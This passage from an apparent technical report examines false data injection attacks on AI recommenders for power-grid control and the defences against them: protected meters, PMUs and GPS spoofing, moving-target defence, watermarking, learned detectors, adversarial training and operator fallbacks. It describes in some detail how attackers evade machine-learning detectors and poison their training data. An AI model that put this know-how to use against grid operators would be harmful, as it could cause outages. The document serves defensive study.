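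Switching can undo this protection. Suppose the operator has protected the meters on lines 1–2 and 1–3, then opens line 1–2 for maintenance. The meter on that line now reads zero and gives no information about the angle at bus 2, so an attacker could falsify the flow on line 2–3. A control room that follows a recommender's switching advice would have to check after every switching action that the protected meters are still sufficient. It would also have to protect the data on switch positions.

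### Independent sensors and their clocks

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the voltage angle directly, while conventional state estimation calculates it from other readings. The PMU stamps each measurement with the time from GPS satellites, so software can compare angles at distant substations. In the three-bus network, the false flows of 70, 80 and 10 MW imply an angle of −80 at bus 3. Trustworthy PMUs at buses 1 and 3 would show the true value of −90.

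PMUs depend on accurate time, and the civilian GPS signal they use has no encryption. Saadedeen and Pal (2021), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on Phasor Measurement Units*, used an inexpensive, widely available radio inside a shielded box to make a small PMU accept a counterfeit signal. A clock error of Δt seconds shifts the measured angle by

360° × f × Δt

where f is the grid frequency. On a 60-hertz grid, an error of one millisecond shifts the angle by 21.6 degrees. Saadedeen and Pal cite an earlier experiment in which an error of about 7 milliseconds shifted it by about 150 degrees. In another, the false difference between two buses exceeded 7 degrees, which they say could be enough to make automatic schemes disconnect consumers.

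One proposed defence against false GPS signals places three GPS receivers a mile from the phasor measurement unit (PMU), in different directions. If the time from at least two of them differs from the PMU's clock, the system reports an attack. A weak transmitter near the substation would not reach the receivers, but they would need to be farther away if the transmitter were stronger.

*Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grids to GPS Spoofing* (Risbud, Gatsis and Taha, 2018) proposes a software remedy that estimates the effect of the false GPS signals together with the state of the grid. It worked in tests on standard grids, but it needs a grid with plenty of measurements because every extra unknown uses up a spare one.

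### Changing the lines

Moving-target defence changes the grid or its data so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. It usually uses devices on transmission lines to adjust the lines' reactance, the electrical property that determines how much power flows for a given angle difference. This changes the matrix H, so an attacker who still uses the old H will add changes to the data that no longer agree with one another.

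The change in reactance has to be large enough for the false data to stand out from ordinary meter error. If the operator raises the reactance of line 1–3 in the three-bus network by 20 per cent, the flows must satisfy P12 + P23 = 1.2 × P13, and the true flows on lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 become 65.6, 84.4 and 35.6 MW. An attacker who does not know about the change adds the same 10, −10 and −20 MW. The readings violate this equation by only 2 MW, so J is 1.2, below the threshold of 3.84, and the attack goes undetected. If the operator raises the reactance by 50 per cent instead, the mismatch is 5 MW, J is 5.9 and the test raises an alarm.

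The position of the devices also affects which attacks they can expose. Suppose an attacker adds 10 MW to the reading for line 1–2 and subtracts 10 MW from the reading for line 2–3, leaving the reading for line 1–3 unchanged. The false readings satisfy both the old rule and the new one, so no change to line 1–3 will expose them. Chen and colleagues put devices on seven of the 20 lines in the 14-bus test grid.

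The researchers tested the defence against disguised attacks, which pass the residual test and also contain small extra changes to evade a neural network trained to detect false data. They combined the line changes with a pool of ten such networks, made by randomly altering the weights of one network ten times and retraining each copy on different simulated attacks. They then combined the copies' outputs by vote.

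| Defence on the 14-bus grid | Disguised attacks detected | Rise in dispatch cost |
|---|---|---|
| Residual test with small line changes | 9% | 0.1% |
| Residual test with large line changes | Over 99% | 1.6% |
| Pool of networks alone | 94.2% | None |
| Pool of networks with small line changes | Over 99% | 0.1% |

The extra cost arises because the operator normally sets the lines for the cheapest dispatch. On the 118-bus grid studied by Verma, Shi and colleagues, where dispatch cost about 135,000 dollars an hour, an extra 1.6 per cent would come to roughly 19 million dollars a year, and 0.1 per cent to 1.2 million. These figures are rough because the percentages come from a much smaller grid. Chen and colleagues also leave out the cost of buying and maintaining the devices.

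These results depend on the attacker's knowledge of the grid being out of date. Chen and colleagues rely on earlier work which found that changing the line settings every few hours is often enough, but an attacker who learns the new settings sooner can again construct a stealthy attack. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) also points out that most existing methods choose a single plan for each operating condition, so an attacker who has observed the same condition before may be able to predict the plan.

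### Shuffling the data

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the labels on the data instead of changing the lines. A computer that collects PMU readings uses a secret number to swap the identities of the sensors, and the control centre swaps them back. An attacker who tampers with the data in between does not know which reading belongs to which sensor. In the three-bus network, the changes meant for lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 might instead affect lines 1–3, 2–3 and 1–2. The control centre would then receive 40, 100 and 20 MW, and J would rise to 533.

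In simulations on grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses, this method detected more than 93 per cent of attacks that would otherwise have passed the residual test. It still detected more than 92 per cent when the attacker was a learning agent that observed the defender's latest settings and adapted to them. Reshuffling leaves a short gap in protection, which averaged 2.6 per cent of each three-second cycle in hardware tests.

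The secret number is the main weak point. When an attacker had stolen it and the system shuffled only a few sensors, more attacks got through than with no shuffling. Haider and colleagues reduce this risk by restoring some sensors' labels from predictions instead of the secret number. Their defence assumes the attacker cannot tamper with the PMUs themselves. Shuffling also cannot protect data after the control centre has restored the labels.

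### Small signals with a known echo

A control room can also disturb the grid slightly and check whether the expected response appears in the readings. *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017) applies one form of this, called dynamic watermarking, to power plants. Each plant adds a small random signal to its output. The signal's statistical distribution can be public, but the actual sequence is known only at the plant. The signal leaves predictable traces in unaltered measurements that are missing from heavily distorted ones.

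In the three-bus network, moving 3 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2 lowers the flow on line 1–3 by 1 MW, and moving it back raises the flow by the same amount. The meter has a standard error of 1 MW, so a single probe is weak evidence. Averaging the responses to 25 probes, made in a secret random order, reduces the standard error to 1/√25, or 0.2 MW, which makes a 1 MW response easy to recognise. At one probe every five minutes, this takes about two hours, or longer if loads are also changing.

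A simple echo test adds a new signal to the grid and checks whether it appears in the readings. This would expose a replay of old readings, which contain no trace of the signal. But it would miss the classical stealthy attack, in which the attacker adds a constant falsification Hc to live readings, because the echo stays intact. Here H is the matrix that relates the grid's state to its readings, and c is the error the attacker introduces into the state estimate.

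In *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), watermarking was the only one of four methods that detected a certain class of attack on a real system. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) explains that some of watermarking's mathematical guarantees apply only to certain attacks and others only to systems with a particular structure. The tests the paper builds on are also asymptotic, so their guarantees hold only as the number of observations grows without limit.

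Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, adapted the method for companies that control many small solar systems and batteries but have no model of the local grid. Their software makes small secret changes to the active power P and reactive power Q of some devices and looks for the resulting voltage change at others:

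ΔV ≈ xₚΔP + x_qΔQ + e

The method estimates the two sensitivities, xₚ and x_q, from earlier responses, and e is noise from changing loads, solar output and meters. It detected attacks in simulations of 13-bus and 123-bus distribution grids. The sensitivities are valid only near the current operating conditions, so a large switching action would change the response. A delayed or lost message can also remove the response, so a missing response does not prove an attack.

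### From recurrent to graph neural networks

Learned detectors are trained on examples to distinguish normal readings from false ones, and they need no new equipment on the lines. Recurrent neural networks process readings in order and carry information forward from earlier steps, which helps them recognise changes that look odd only in sequence. Graph neural networks pass information between buses that are joined by a line. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) explains that researchers turned to graph networks because earlier networks ignored how the grid is connected. Many newer detectors use both the order of readings and the layout of the grid.

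Published detection rates are high. *Spatio-Temporal Graph-Based Generation and Detection of Adversarial False Data Injection Evasion Attacks* (Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier results of 96 per cent for recurrent networks, 83 to 96 per cent for a graph network, and accuracy of up to 99 per cent for detectors that combine time and location. The review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a graph detector that outperformed existing ones on grids of 14, 118 and 300 buses, and whose computing needs grew only in proportion to the size of the grid.

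Abdulin and Narimani (2026), in *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework*, combined a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with two kinds of graph filter. They tested the detector on the 118-bus and 300-bus grids with load patterns from New York. Its best F1 scores were 93.91 per cent for detecting an attack and 84.97 per cent for locating it. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alerts that are real. Locating an attack is harder than detecting it but very useful, because an operator has to know which readings to discard.

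Some methods try to correct the estimate instead of raising an alert. Liu and colleagues report that the recurrent network in *CHIMERA* neutralised 91.74 per cent of the attacks that would have changed the list of dangerous failures.

In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) compared two fairly simple detectors on simulated stealthy attacks against full AC state estimation. Each attack shifted one voltage angle a little further at every step. One detector, a trend test, predicts the next angle from recent ones and adds up the prediction errors. The other, a pattern test, learns how the angles and voltages normally vary together and measures how far the current estimate departs from that pattern. The researchers set both to raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of normal runs.

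| Shift per step | Trend test, 14-bus | Pattern test, 14-bus | Trend test, 118-bus | Pattern test, 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |
| False alarms in normal runs | 4.5% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

The trend test fails against an attacker who changes the data slowly, because the false trend gradually becomes part of the test's baseline. The pattern test depends on the size of the accumulated error rather than how fast it grows, but it still missed about half of the slowest attacks on the larger grid. An attacker who controls many meters could also evade it with false readings that resemble an ordinary change in load. The simulations used synthetic loads, and real loads may follow a less regular pattern.

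### Attacks on the detectors themselves

An attacker who knows about a learned detector can look for false readings that it accepts. Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on 1,200 normal states of the 14-bus grid and 1,200 stealthy attacks. They then used a search program to generate many variations of each attack and keep those the detector was least likely to catch. Every variation still passed the residual test. The detector's average F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.33. In a version where some lines had no meters, the detector caught 26 per cent of the attacks, and training it on such attacks raised this to 53 per cent.

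Chen and colleagues tested four common ways of hardening a neural network, including training it on disguised attacks. The hardened networks were right about 90 to 99 per cent of the time on ordinary data, but they detected none of the disguised attacks on any of three test grids. The attacker in these tests knew the networks' current settings, whereas the attacker facing the moving-target defence had only out-of-date knowledge. That difference in knowledge mostly explains why the moving-target defence detected over 99 per cent of attacks and the hardened networks detected none. An operator should not expect the higher figure if the defence's current settings leak.

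Attackers with less knowledge are less able to evade detection. In the evasion study by Takiddin and colleagues, attacks made with full knowledge reduced detection rates by 5 to 26 per cent more than traditional attacks did. When attackers had to invent a realistic substitute for the grid, the figure was 3 to 13 per cent.

Poisoned training data, such as undetected attacks recorded as normal, weakens a detector before it enters service. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning*, added mislabelled attacks to the training data for grids of 14, 39 and 118 buses until the attacks made up 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the data.

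| Type of detector | Fall in detection rate at the highest level of poisoning |
|---|---|
| Simple models, such as decision trees | 17–29% |
| Deep networks that ignore the grid's layout | 10–21% |
| Graph network trained on labelled attacks | 9–11% |
| Graph autoencoder trained on data labelled normal | 1.6–3.7% |

The autoencoder learns to reproduce normal readings and flags those it reproduces badly. It still detected about 97 per cent of attacks, including types absent from its training data. The poisoning test is severe, because even the lowest level would mean that one in ten training records came from an unnoticed attack.

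Some defences against attacks also raise more false alarms. On a separate set of recorded attacks, Hoque and colleagues added random noise to the inputs many times and took a majority vote of the detector's results. This raised the average F1 score under attack from 0.67 to 0.80, but the detector then flagged 9.1 per cent of normal cases.

### Why test results can be too good

The way researchers split their data can inflate a detector's test score. In a random split, they shuffle all the records and set some aside for testing. Grid data change slowly, so a test record from 10:05 may have near-copies from 10:00 and 10:10 in the training set. The detector can then score well by memorizing those near-copies. In a control room, it would have to classify data recorded after its training, when loads and grid connections may have changed.

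Hoque and colleagues measured how detection scores changed with the way data were split for training and testing, using 1,529 half-second samples of recorded grid measurements and network traffic. The average F1 score was 0.96 with a random split and 0.93 when they kept neighbouring samples together. It fell to 0.88 when they repeatedly trained on earlier data and tested on later data, and to 0.80 on the final quarter of the recordings. Four other types of model also lost between 0.05 and 0.12 when tested on later data, with the largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.87, in the model that made the most use of time.

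Even the lower scores may be too high. Each type of attack came from a separate recording session, so a detector could have learned to recognise the session (for example, by its traffic volume) instead of the attack.

Researchers rarely have records of real attacks, so they generate false data with a formula, often the same one for training and testing. A detector may therefore learn patterns specific to that formula. Takiddin and colleagues warn in their evasion study that a detector with a 99 per cent detection rate is not necessarily effective, because most tests use simple attacks, fairly small datasets and a grid whose connections never change. Fixed connections are particularly unrealistic when the AI system's purpose is to recommend changes to them.

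A convincing test would train the detector on earlier data and evaluate it on later data. It would include unfamiliar attacks, attackers who adapt to the detector, and attack-free days with switching, storms and broken meters.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. A year contains 105,120 five-minute checks. Suppose that 12 of them contain an attack, so the base rate is 12 in 105,120, or about 0.011 per cent, and that the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks. It will raise about 12 true alerts. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 105,108 normal checks, it will raise about 1,051 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

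true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts) = 11.9 / (11.9 + 1,051) = 1.1%

| False-alarm rate per check | False alerts per year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,255 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,051 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 53% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 92% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, operators would investigate about three false alerts a day and find a real attack roughly once a month, so they would probably stop taking the alerts seriously. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly help. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01 per cent, 36 per cent of alerts would be real attacks, even if the detector caught only half of all attacks.

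F1 scores can hide this. The detector with 1 per cent false alarms has an F1 score of 0.99 in a test where half the samples are attacks, but only 0.02 at the base rate above.

The number of attacks is an assumption because nobody knows the true figure. If only one check in ten years contained an attack, about 99 per cent of alerts would be false even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless the reader knows what period it covers. Hoque and colleagues measured a rate of 1.1 per cent per 40-step run for the pattern test on the 118-bus grid. If each step lasted five minutes, a year would contain 2,628 such runs and about 29 false alarms. However, this rate comes from a single false alarm in 90 runs, so the true figure could be several times higher.

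### What a useful detector has to achieve

At least half of a detector's alerts will be real only if its false-alarm rate is no higher than about the base rate of attacks multiplied by the share of attacks it catches. In the example, this limit is 0.011 per cent per check, or roughly one false alert a month. None of the learned detectors described above has shown such a low rate on real grid data.

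Proving that a detector rarely raises false alarms would take a long trial. If it raises none in N independent checks of normal data, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/N. Showing a rate below 0.01 per cent would therefore take 30,000 checks without a false alarm, or 104 days at one check every five minutes. Neighbouring checks are not fully independent, so a trial should last longer and cover different seasons.

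A detector can miss some false readings and still catch an attack, because an attacker usually has to keep up the deception. If an attack lasts an hour and spans 12 checks, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting it, the probability of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.7¹², or 98.6 per cent. Detection might still come too late to prevent a harmful action, so operators also need to know how long it normally takes.

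Making fewer checks also reduces false alerts. If a recommender proposes three actions a day and the control room checks the data only before accepting one, a detector with 1 per cent false alarms will raise about 11 false alerts a year instead of 1,051. These checks would stop many needless actions, but they would miss an overload hidden by false data, because the recommender would propose no action and so trigger no check. The control room could also check the data when lines are heavily loaded and the recommender has proposed nothing, though this would produce some extra alerts.

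### How to combine several checks

A control room that raises an alert when either of two checks flags the data catches more attacks but also gets the false alarms from both. Two independent checks, each with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, would produce about 2,090 false alerts a year. Requiring both checks to flag the data would cut that to about 11, and 98 per cent of attacks would still trigger an alert if each check independently catches 99 per cent. More than half of the alerts would then be real.

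In practice, checks are rarely this independent. A broken meter, a storm or an unrecorded switching action may set off both checks at once. If one in ten false alarms from the first check also triggered the second, there would be about 105 false alerts a year, and only about one alert in ten would be real. Pairing a neural network with another that reads the same data therefore helps less than pairing it with a meter that has its own communication link.

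Agreement is also the wrong requirement when only one of the checks can detect a particular attack. Hoque and colleagues showed this on the 14-bus grid by comparing message data with the residuals from state estimation. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and measured about 6 per cent:

| Attack | Detected from message data | Detected from residuals | Detected from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
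| Disrupted communication with correct values | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Crudely altered values | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Stealthy altered values | 6% | 7% | 6% |

A 6 per cent detection rate is no better than chance because the detector also flags 6 per cent of normal data. A control room that required both checks to agree would miss nearly all of these attacks. Combining the checks in one detector solved this problem for the first two attacks but not for the third, which left no trace in either source. On recorded substation traffic, a detector that used only message headers found 87 to 98 per cent of blocked or replayed messages but only 11 to 35 per cent of attacks that changed values. It raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift.

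It is better to weigh each alert by how much more often it occurs during an attack than in normal operation. In the example, the odds that a given check contains an attack start at about 1 to 8,760. If a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of normal checks, an alert from it multiplies those odds by 99, to about 1 to 88. A second, independent alert from an equally accurate detector raises them to slightly better than even.

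The control room can therefore have a first alert trigger a second check automatically, before anyone is interrupted. Hoque and colleagues propose a similar step for uncertain cases, which their system sends to be verified against physical measurements. For a suspicious reading on line 1–3, the software could compare the estimate with a protected meter or a PMU and, if there is time, look for the echo of a small signal. If the second check supports the first, the software should send the operator one message that lists the doubtful readings and the evidence against them. If a protected meter differs from the estimate by many times its normal error, that alone should trigger the message, even if every learned detector classifies the data as normal.

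## What limits the harm when false data gets through?

No detector catches every attack, so a control room also needs defences for when false data reaches the recommender. Some of the harm comes from a policy that switches to a bad action after a tiny change in its inputs, and better training can reduce it. The rest comes from advice that would be right if the readings were true, and only information from another source can expose that kind of mistake.

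### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself. Agah and colleagues give the goal as

min_θ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here x is the input, δ the attacker's change to it, y the correct output, θ the model's weights and L the size of the model's error. One step finds the change that causes the largest error, and the next adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Agah and colleagues call this the most effective defence of its kind, but they also cite researchers who avoided it because it needs so much computing.

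Chung and Zhang used it on the voltage controller described earlier. The controller trained for 9,000 episodes, each covering one simulated day. It saw only true data for the first 1,000, because strong attacks early on can make training unstable. After that, with a probability of one half, the program replaced the next state of the grid with a false version built to do as much damage as possible. The controller then learned to value each action as

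r + γ max Q(s′_adv, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′_adv the falsified next state, Q the predicted future reward of an action a′ in that state, and γ a factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. As noted earlier, the trained controller had no voltage violations under attack, but the test used the same type of attack as the training.

Robust reinforcement learning methods prepare a policy for the worst case within a set of possible states. Someone has to choose the size of that set, and Chung and Zhang chose a limit of 10 per cent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024) instead uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate a range that should contain the true value with a chosen frequency. This suits ordinary uncertainty about load and solar output, but past errors don't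 predict how much an attacker will alter the data.

### Training against line outages

Most results for agents that manage congestion come from training in which an opponent disconnects lines. The agent receives accurate data about each outage, so it learns to run a weakened grid but not to handle false readings.

Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, compared four agents on two L2RPN tasks that differ mainly in whether they include an opponent. The opponent disconnected one of ten lines for four hours, at most once a day, and favoured heavily loaded lines. Doing nothing scores 0, and completing a scenario scores at least 80.

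| Agent | Opponent in training | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |

The agent without such training lost 39 points, and the others lost between 10 and 29. Omnes and colleagues warn against a firm conclusion because only one strong agent lacked the training. They also simulated the loss of each target line at every step to see whether the agents had prepared for it. Only rl_agnet was clearly better than a simple program that only reconnects lines. The researchers think the other agents did well in the competition by repairing the damage after each outage. That would not satisfy the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to be ready before an outage.

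In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled comparison on a 36-substation part of the 118-bus grid. They trained an attacker to find the outages that most hurt a competition-winning agent, with at least 50 steps (about four hours) between attacks. They then trained copies of the agent for 100 more rounds against different attackers. Each test lasted up to 864 steps, or three days.

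| Attacker in the extra training | Score without attack | Steps survived without attack | Steps survived, random outages | Steps survived, learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random outages | 42.2 | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 44.9 | 776 | 91 | 39 |
| Learned attacker | 56.3 | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Practice against the learned attacker helped the agent with every kind of outage, though it still failed after little more than a day on average. This practice also improved its normal performance. Longer training alone does not explain that improvement, because agents that practised on random outages trained for just as long and barely improved. Those agents also gained no protection from the learned attacker.

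Outage training might even do harm when the data is false. The agent has learned to act quickly when line 2–3 opens, so if a false switch position makes a closed line appear open, the agent may respond more readily to an outage that never happened.

### Unfamiliar attacks and the price of caution

Pan and colleagues kept their attacker fixed while the agent learned. They do not report a test in which a new attacker studied the hardened agent for remaining weaknesses. Chen and colleagues ran that kind of test on hardened attack detectors, as described earlier, and the detectors caught none of the attacks.

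A defence can rely on the rules of one simulated opponent. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition controller that completed 189 of 208 scenarios on a 118-bus grid with surprise outages. The benchmark's opponent cancels an attack on a region if any of its target lines there is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region when the grid can spare it. A real attacker would not follow this rule, and the disconnected lines would leave a real grid with less spare capacity.

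Training a recommender against false readings also leads it to propose needless precautions when readings are correct, and better methods cannot remove this drawback. In the three-bus network, line 1–3 has a limit of 85 MW. If the reading is 80 MW and may be wrong by 10 MW, the true flow could be 90 MW. A recommender that allows for this has to propose moving 15 MW of generation to bus 2, which costs 600 euros an hour. If the reading was correct, the operator has paid for the same needless action that an attacker might have tried to cause. Suppose the line spends 500 hours a year between 75 and 85 MW, spread evenly over that range. The precaution would then cost about 300,000 euros a year, even without an attack.

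Outage training did not reduce performance in normal conditions, possibly because learning to manage without a line is useful on ordinary days, unlike learning to distrust correct readings.

### What a formal proof can guarantee

A test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a neural network has a certain property for every input within a range. In the earlier example, the recommended action led by 1 point, and a 1 per cent change in any one of 100 inputs moved the lead by 0.02 points. If the effects simply add up, changing every input by 0.5 per cent can remove at most 1 point, so no combination of smaller changes can alter the recommendation and nobody needs to test them.

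Real networks are harder to check because they are not linear. In the most common type, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is linear and easy to check, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Chung and Zhang's controller has four layers of 512 such units, which gives up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ patterns, a number with more than 600 digits. Verification programs avoid checking most of these patterns because many units cannot change state when the inputs vary only slightly. The programs can also calculate rough outer limits for each unit's value, which is much faster but may fail to prove a true claim.

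Exact proofs are therefore most practical for small neural networks and narrow input ranges. A larger grid usually means more inputs and a larger neural network, both of which make a proof harder. None of the studies of grid recommenders discussed here reports such a proof.

The property proved matters as much as the size of the range the proof covers. A recommender that always proposes doing nothing would give provably stable advice. A proof that no proposed action overloads a line in any state within the range would be more useful, but it needs a model of the grid and fails if a switch position in the model is wrong. It also does not apply outside the range, and the stealthy attack on the three-bus network changed the flow on line 2–3 by 67 per cent.

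### Simulating an action before approving it

A simulation can filter out bad advice whatever its cause, as long as it starts from the grid's true state. The controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues relies on this and has no learned decision rule. It simulates each candidate action over the next two five-minute steps with the full AC equations, then chooses the one with the best predicted result. The true-state condition holds in the benchmark, where the observed state is correct.

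In a control room, the operator's own simulation will expose a harmful recommendation if the attacker altered only the data passed to the recommender, because the simulation still starts from an accurate state estimate. If the attacker falsified the field measurements, the simulation has the same error as the recommender and may miss the harm.

In the three-bus network, line 1–3 carries 90 MW but appears to carry 80, and the recommender proposes switching off the 15 MW local plant at bus 2. This adds 5 MW to the line and worsens the overload.

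| Check on the proposal | Flow before (MW) | Flow after (MW) | Result with an 85 MW limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation from the false state estimate | 80 | 85 | Passes |
| Simulation corrected by a protected meter on line 1–3 | 90 | 95 | Fails |
| Worst case if the estimate may be 10 MW too low | 90 | 95 | Fails |
| Worst case over loads within 20% of a separate forecast | 93 | 98 | Fails |

Protecting the meters is the simplest remedy, and it doesn't reduce capacity. In Xia's solar experiment, a gate that used trustworthy meters blocked nearly all the unsafe requests that passed a gate based on the false estimate, though the stricter gate also rejected some safe requests.

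### Worst-case checks and reversible actions

Where there is no trustworthy meter, the control room can test an action against every state that is still plausible. In mathematical terms, it chooses the action a that minimises

max C(a, s) over all s in S

where S is the set of plausible states and C the harm that the action would do in state s.

The last row of the table uses a forecast to define that set. Suppose the forecast loads are 45 MW at bus 2 and 120 MW at bus 3, and the power plants' own meters show total generation of 165 MW. If neither load can differ from its forecast by more than 20 per cent, line 1–3 must be carrying between 87 and 93 MW. The estimate of 80 MW is outside this range, so the check reveals the false data as well as the bad proposal.

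A load forecast also reduces the cost of guarding against false data. Allowing for an error of 10 MW on a line at its limit means moving 30 MW of generation, which costs 1,200 euros an hour. If the forecast gives loads to within 20 per cent, the uncertainty in this example is only 3 MW, and the same precaution costs 360 euros an hour. But an attacker may also have falsified the forecast, which would make that range unreliable.

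Large grids have too many plausible states to test one by one. Agah and colleagues describe a related method that searches for the most damaging combination of up to three equipment failures and schedules power plants to withstand it. The resulting schedule led to a quarter to a third as many violations of the grid's limits as a conventional one. The method took about 21 minutes on a laptop, which is too slow for a five-minute cycle but fast enough for a decision several hours ahead. It covers only equipment failures, so somebody would have to adapt it to false grid states.

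Preferring reversible actions can shorten a mistake, though it does not prevent one. In the example, the operator could reduce the local plant from 15 to 5 MW instead of shutting it down. This would save 400 euros an hour rather than 600, and the true flow would rise to 93.3 MW rather than 95. If the plant takes hours to restart, giving up the extra 200 euros an hour lets the operator correct the error within minutes.

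Switching is attractive because it costs almost nothing to do or undo. Van der Sar and colleagues include returning to a reference arrangement among the fixed rules that developers add to learning agents. But reversal takes time. The benchmark used by Krame Kadurha and colleagues blocks further changes to a line or substation for three steps, or 15 minutes, after each action, and an overloaded line may disconnect before then.

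### Can operators catch what the checks miss?

Many of the simulations in earlier sections carried out every recommendation automatically. An operator who rejects some of the bad ones will reduce the harm, but nobody has measured by how much when a grid recommender receives false data.

GridOptions gives the operator several plans to compare. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that showing the evidence for and against each option draws on operators' expertise and makes them less likely to trust the tool too much or ignore it, but this is not a test result. CORDIS lists a 2025 user-experience evaluation of an AI tool for congestion management by Viebahn and others, but a tool can be pleasant and clear to use without helping operators recognise false data.

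Giving the operator several options would not help much by itself in the three-bus example. The options might be to switch off the local plant, reduce its output or leave it running, and all three would appear to keep line 1–3 within its limit. The operator would have a better chance of noticing the false data if the screen also showed that every option assumes a load of 75 MW at bus 2, where 45 MW is normal.

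A confidence value can be misleading because it usually reflects how much higher the model scores one action than the others, given its inputs. False readings that describe an ordinary grid state can therefore produce high confidence. A separate indicator for the data would be more useful, such as one showing which readings a protected meter has confirmed and when.

In a 2025 analysis for Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart and colleagues recommend that tools explain their advice in a sentence and show the main factors behind it. They also cite a NERC warning that people tend to assume an AI system reasons as they do. An explanation can describe the calculation correctly and still be wrong about the grid. "Reduce the local plant because line 1–3 has 5 MW to spare" accurately reports false data, but it also names the reading the advice depends on, so the operator knows what to verify.

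Attackers can also use a model's explanations. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, found that attacks guided by explanations did more damage with fewer changes. The tests included intrusion detection and the recognition of power-quality problems, but not a system that recommends grid actions. A control room can still show operators the reasons for a proposal while restricting and recording access to more detailed explanations.

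### Returning to conventional tools

Stewart and colleagues recommend that every AI system have a manual off-switch and also enter a safe mode automatically when its output is outside the expected range or its confidence is low. Operators or cautious fixed rules then take over. Some utilities also run a "watchdog" program that monitors the quality of the input data and the processing time.

A careful attacker could avoid all of these triggers. A 15 MW redispatch is an ordinary proposal, and the recommender might make it quickly and with high confidence. The control room therefore also needs triggers based on independent evidence, such as a disagreement with a protected meter or a grid that does not respond as predicted. If the simulation predicted 85 MW after an action and a protected meter shows 95 MW, the difference is ten times the meter's standard error, and one such result should be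 enough to set off the trigger.

The operator on shift should be able to switch off the recommender without asking anyone, because a harmful action may be minutes away. Switching it back on can wait until specialists have found the cause. But switching it off too easily has risks too. Stewart and colleagues judged the consequences of doing without AI to be moderate for autonomous grid control and high for fault detection. An attacker might make the data visibly bad at peak demand just to get the operator to switch the recommender off.

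The tools operators can fall back on depend on what has failed. If the recommender is faulty but the measurements are sound, they can return to state estimation and their usual simulations. False measurements make those tools unreliable too, so operators then have to work from protected meters, PMUs and telephone calls to substations, and keep lines further below their limits until they know more. They may also have to send engineers to operate substations by hand, as the Ukrainian companies did in 2015. Plans that operators already know well, like those on TenneT's shortlist for GridOptions, would also help if someone can confirm that they suit the current state of the grid.

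These safeguards depend on operators staying in practice. Stewart and colleagues warn that people may lose skills and awareness of the grid as AI takes over their tasks, and may then fail to recognise a risky decision. They recommend that operators keep training in ordinary grid operation as well as on the new tools. They compare safe mode to an autopilot that returns control to the pilots in difficult conditions, so operators take over when the work is hardest. A control room could prepare them for that by scheduling regular shifts without the recommender and by running simulator exercises in which some readings are false.

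### Matching safeguards to the possible harm

Applying every safeguard to every proposal would be slow and expensive. The Idaho analysis offers a way to decide where they matter most. Stewart and colleagues considered 11 uses of AI on the grid and ten kinds of attack or failure, including falsified inputs and poisoned training data. They judged the consequences by criteria such as the size and length of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment, cost, and whether staff could still understand the system. Their report explains four of the overall ratings:

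| Use of AI | Possible effect of falsified inputs | Overall consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment maintenance | Maintenance too early or not at all | Lowest |
| Checking models and storing shared data | Staff accept a faulty model or reject a good one | Moderate |
| Locating faults | Slower restoration of power | Moderate to high |
| Autonomous grid control | Parts of the grid separate or reconnect wrongly | Highest |

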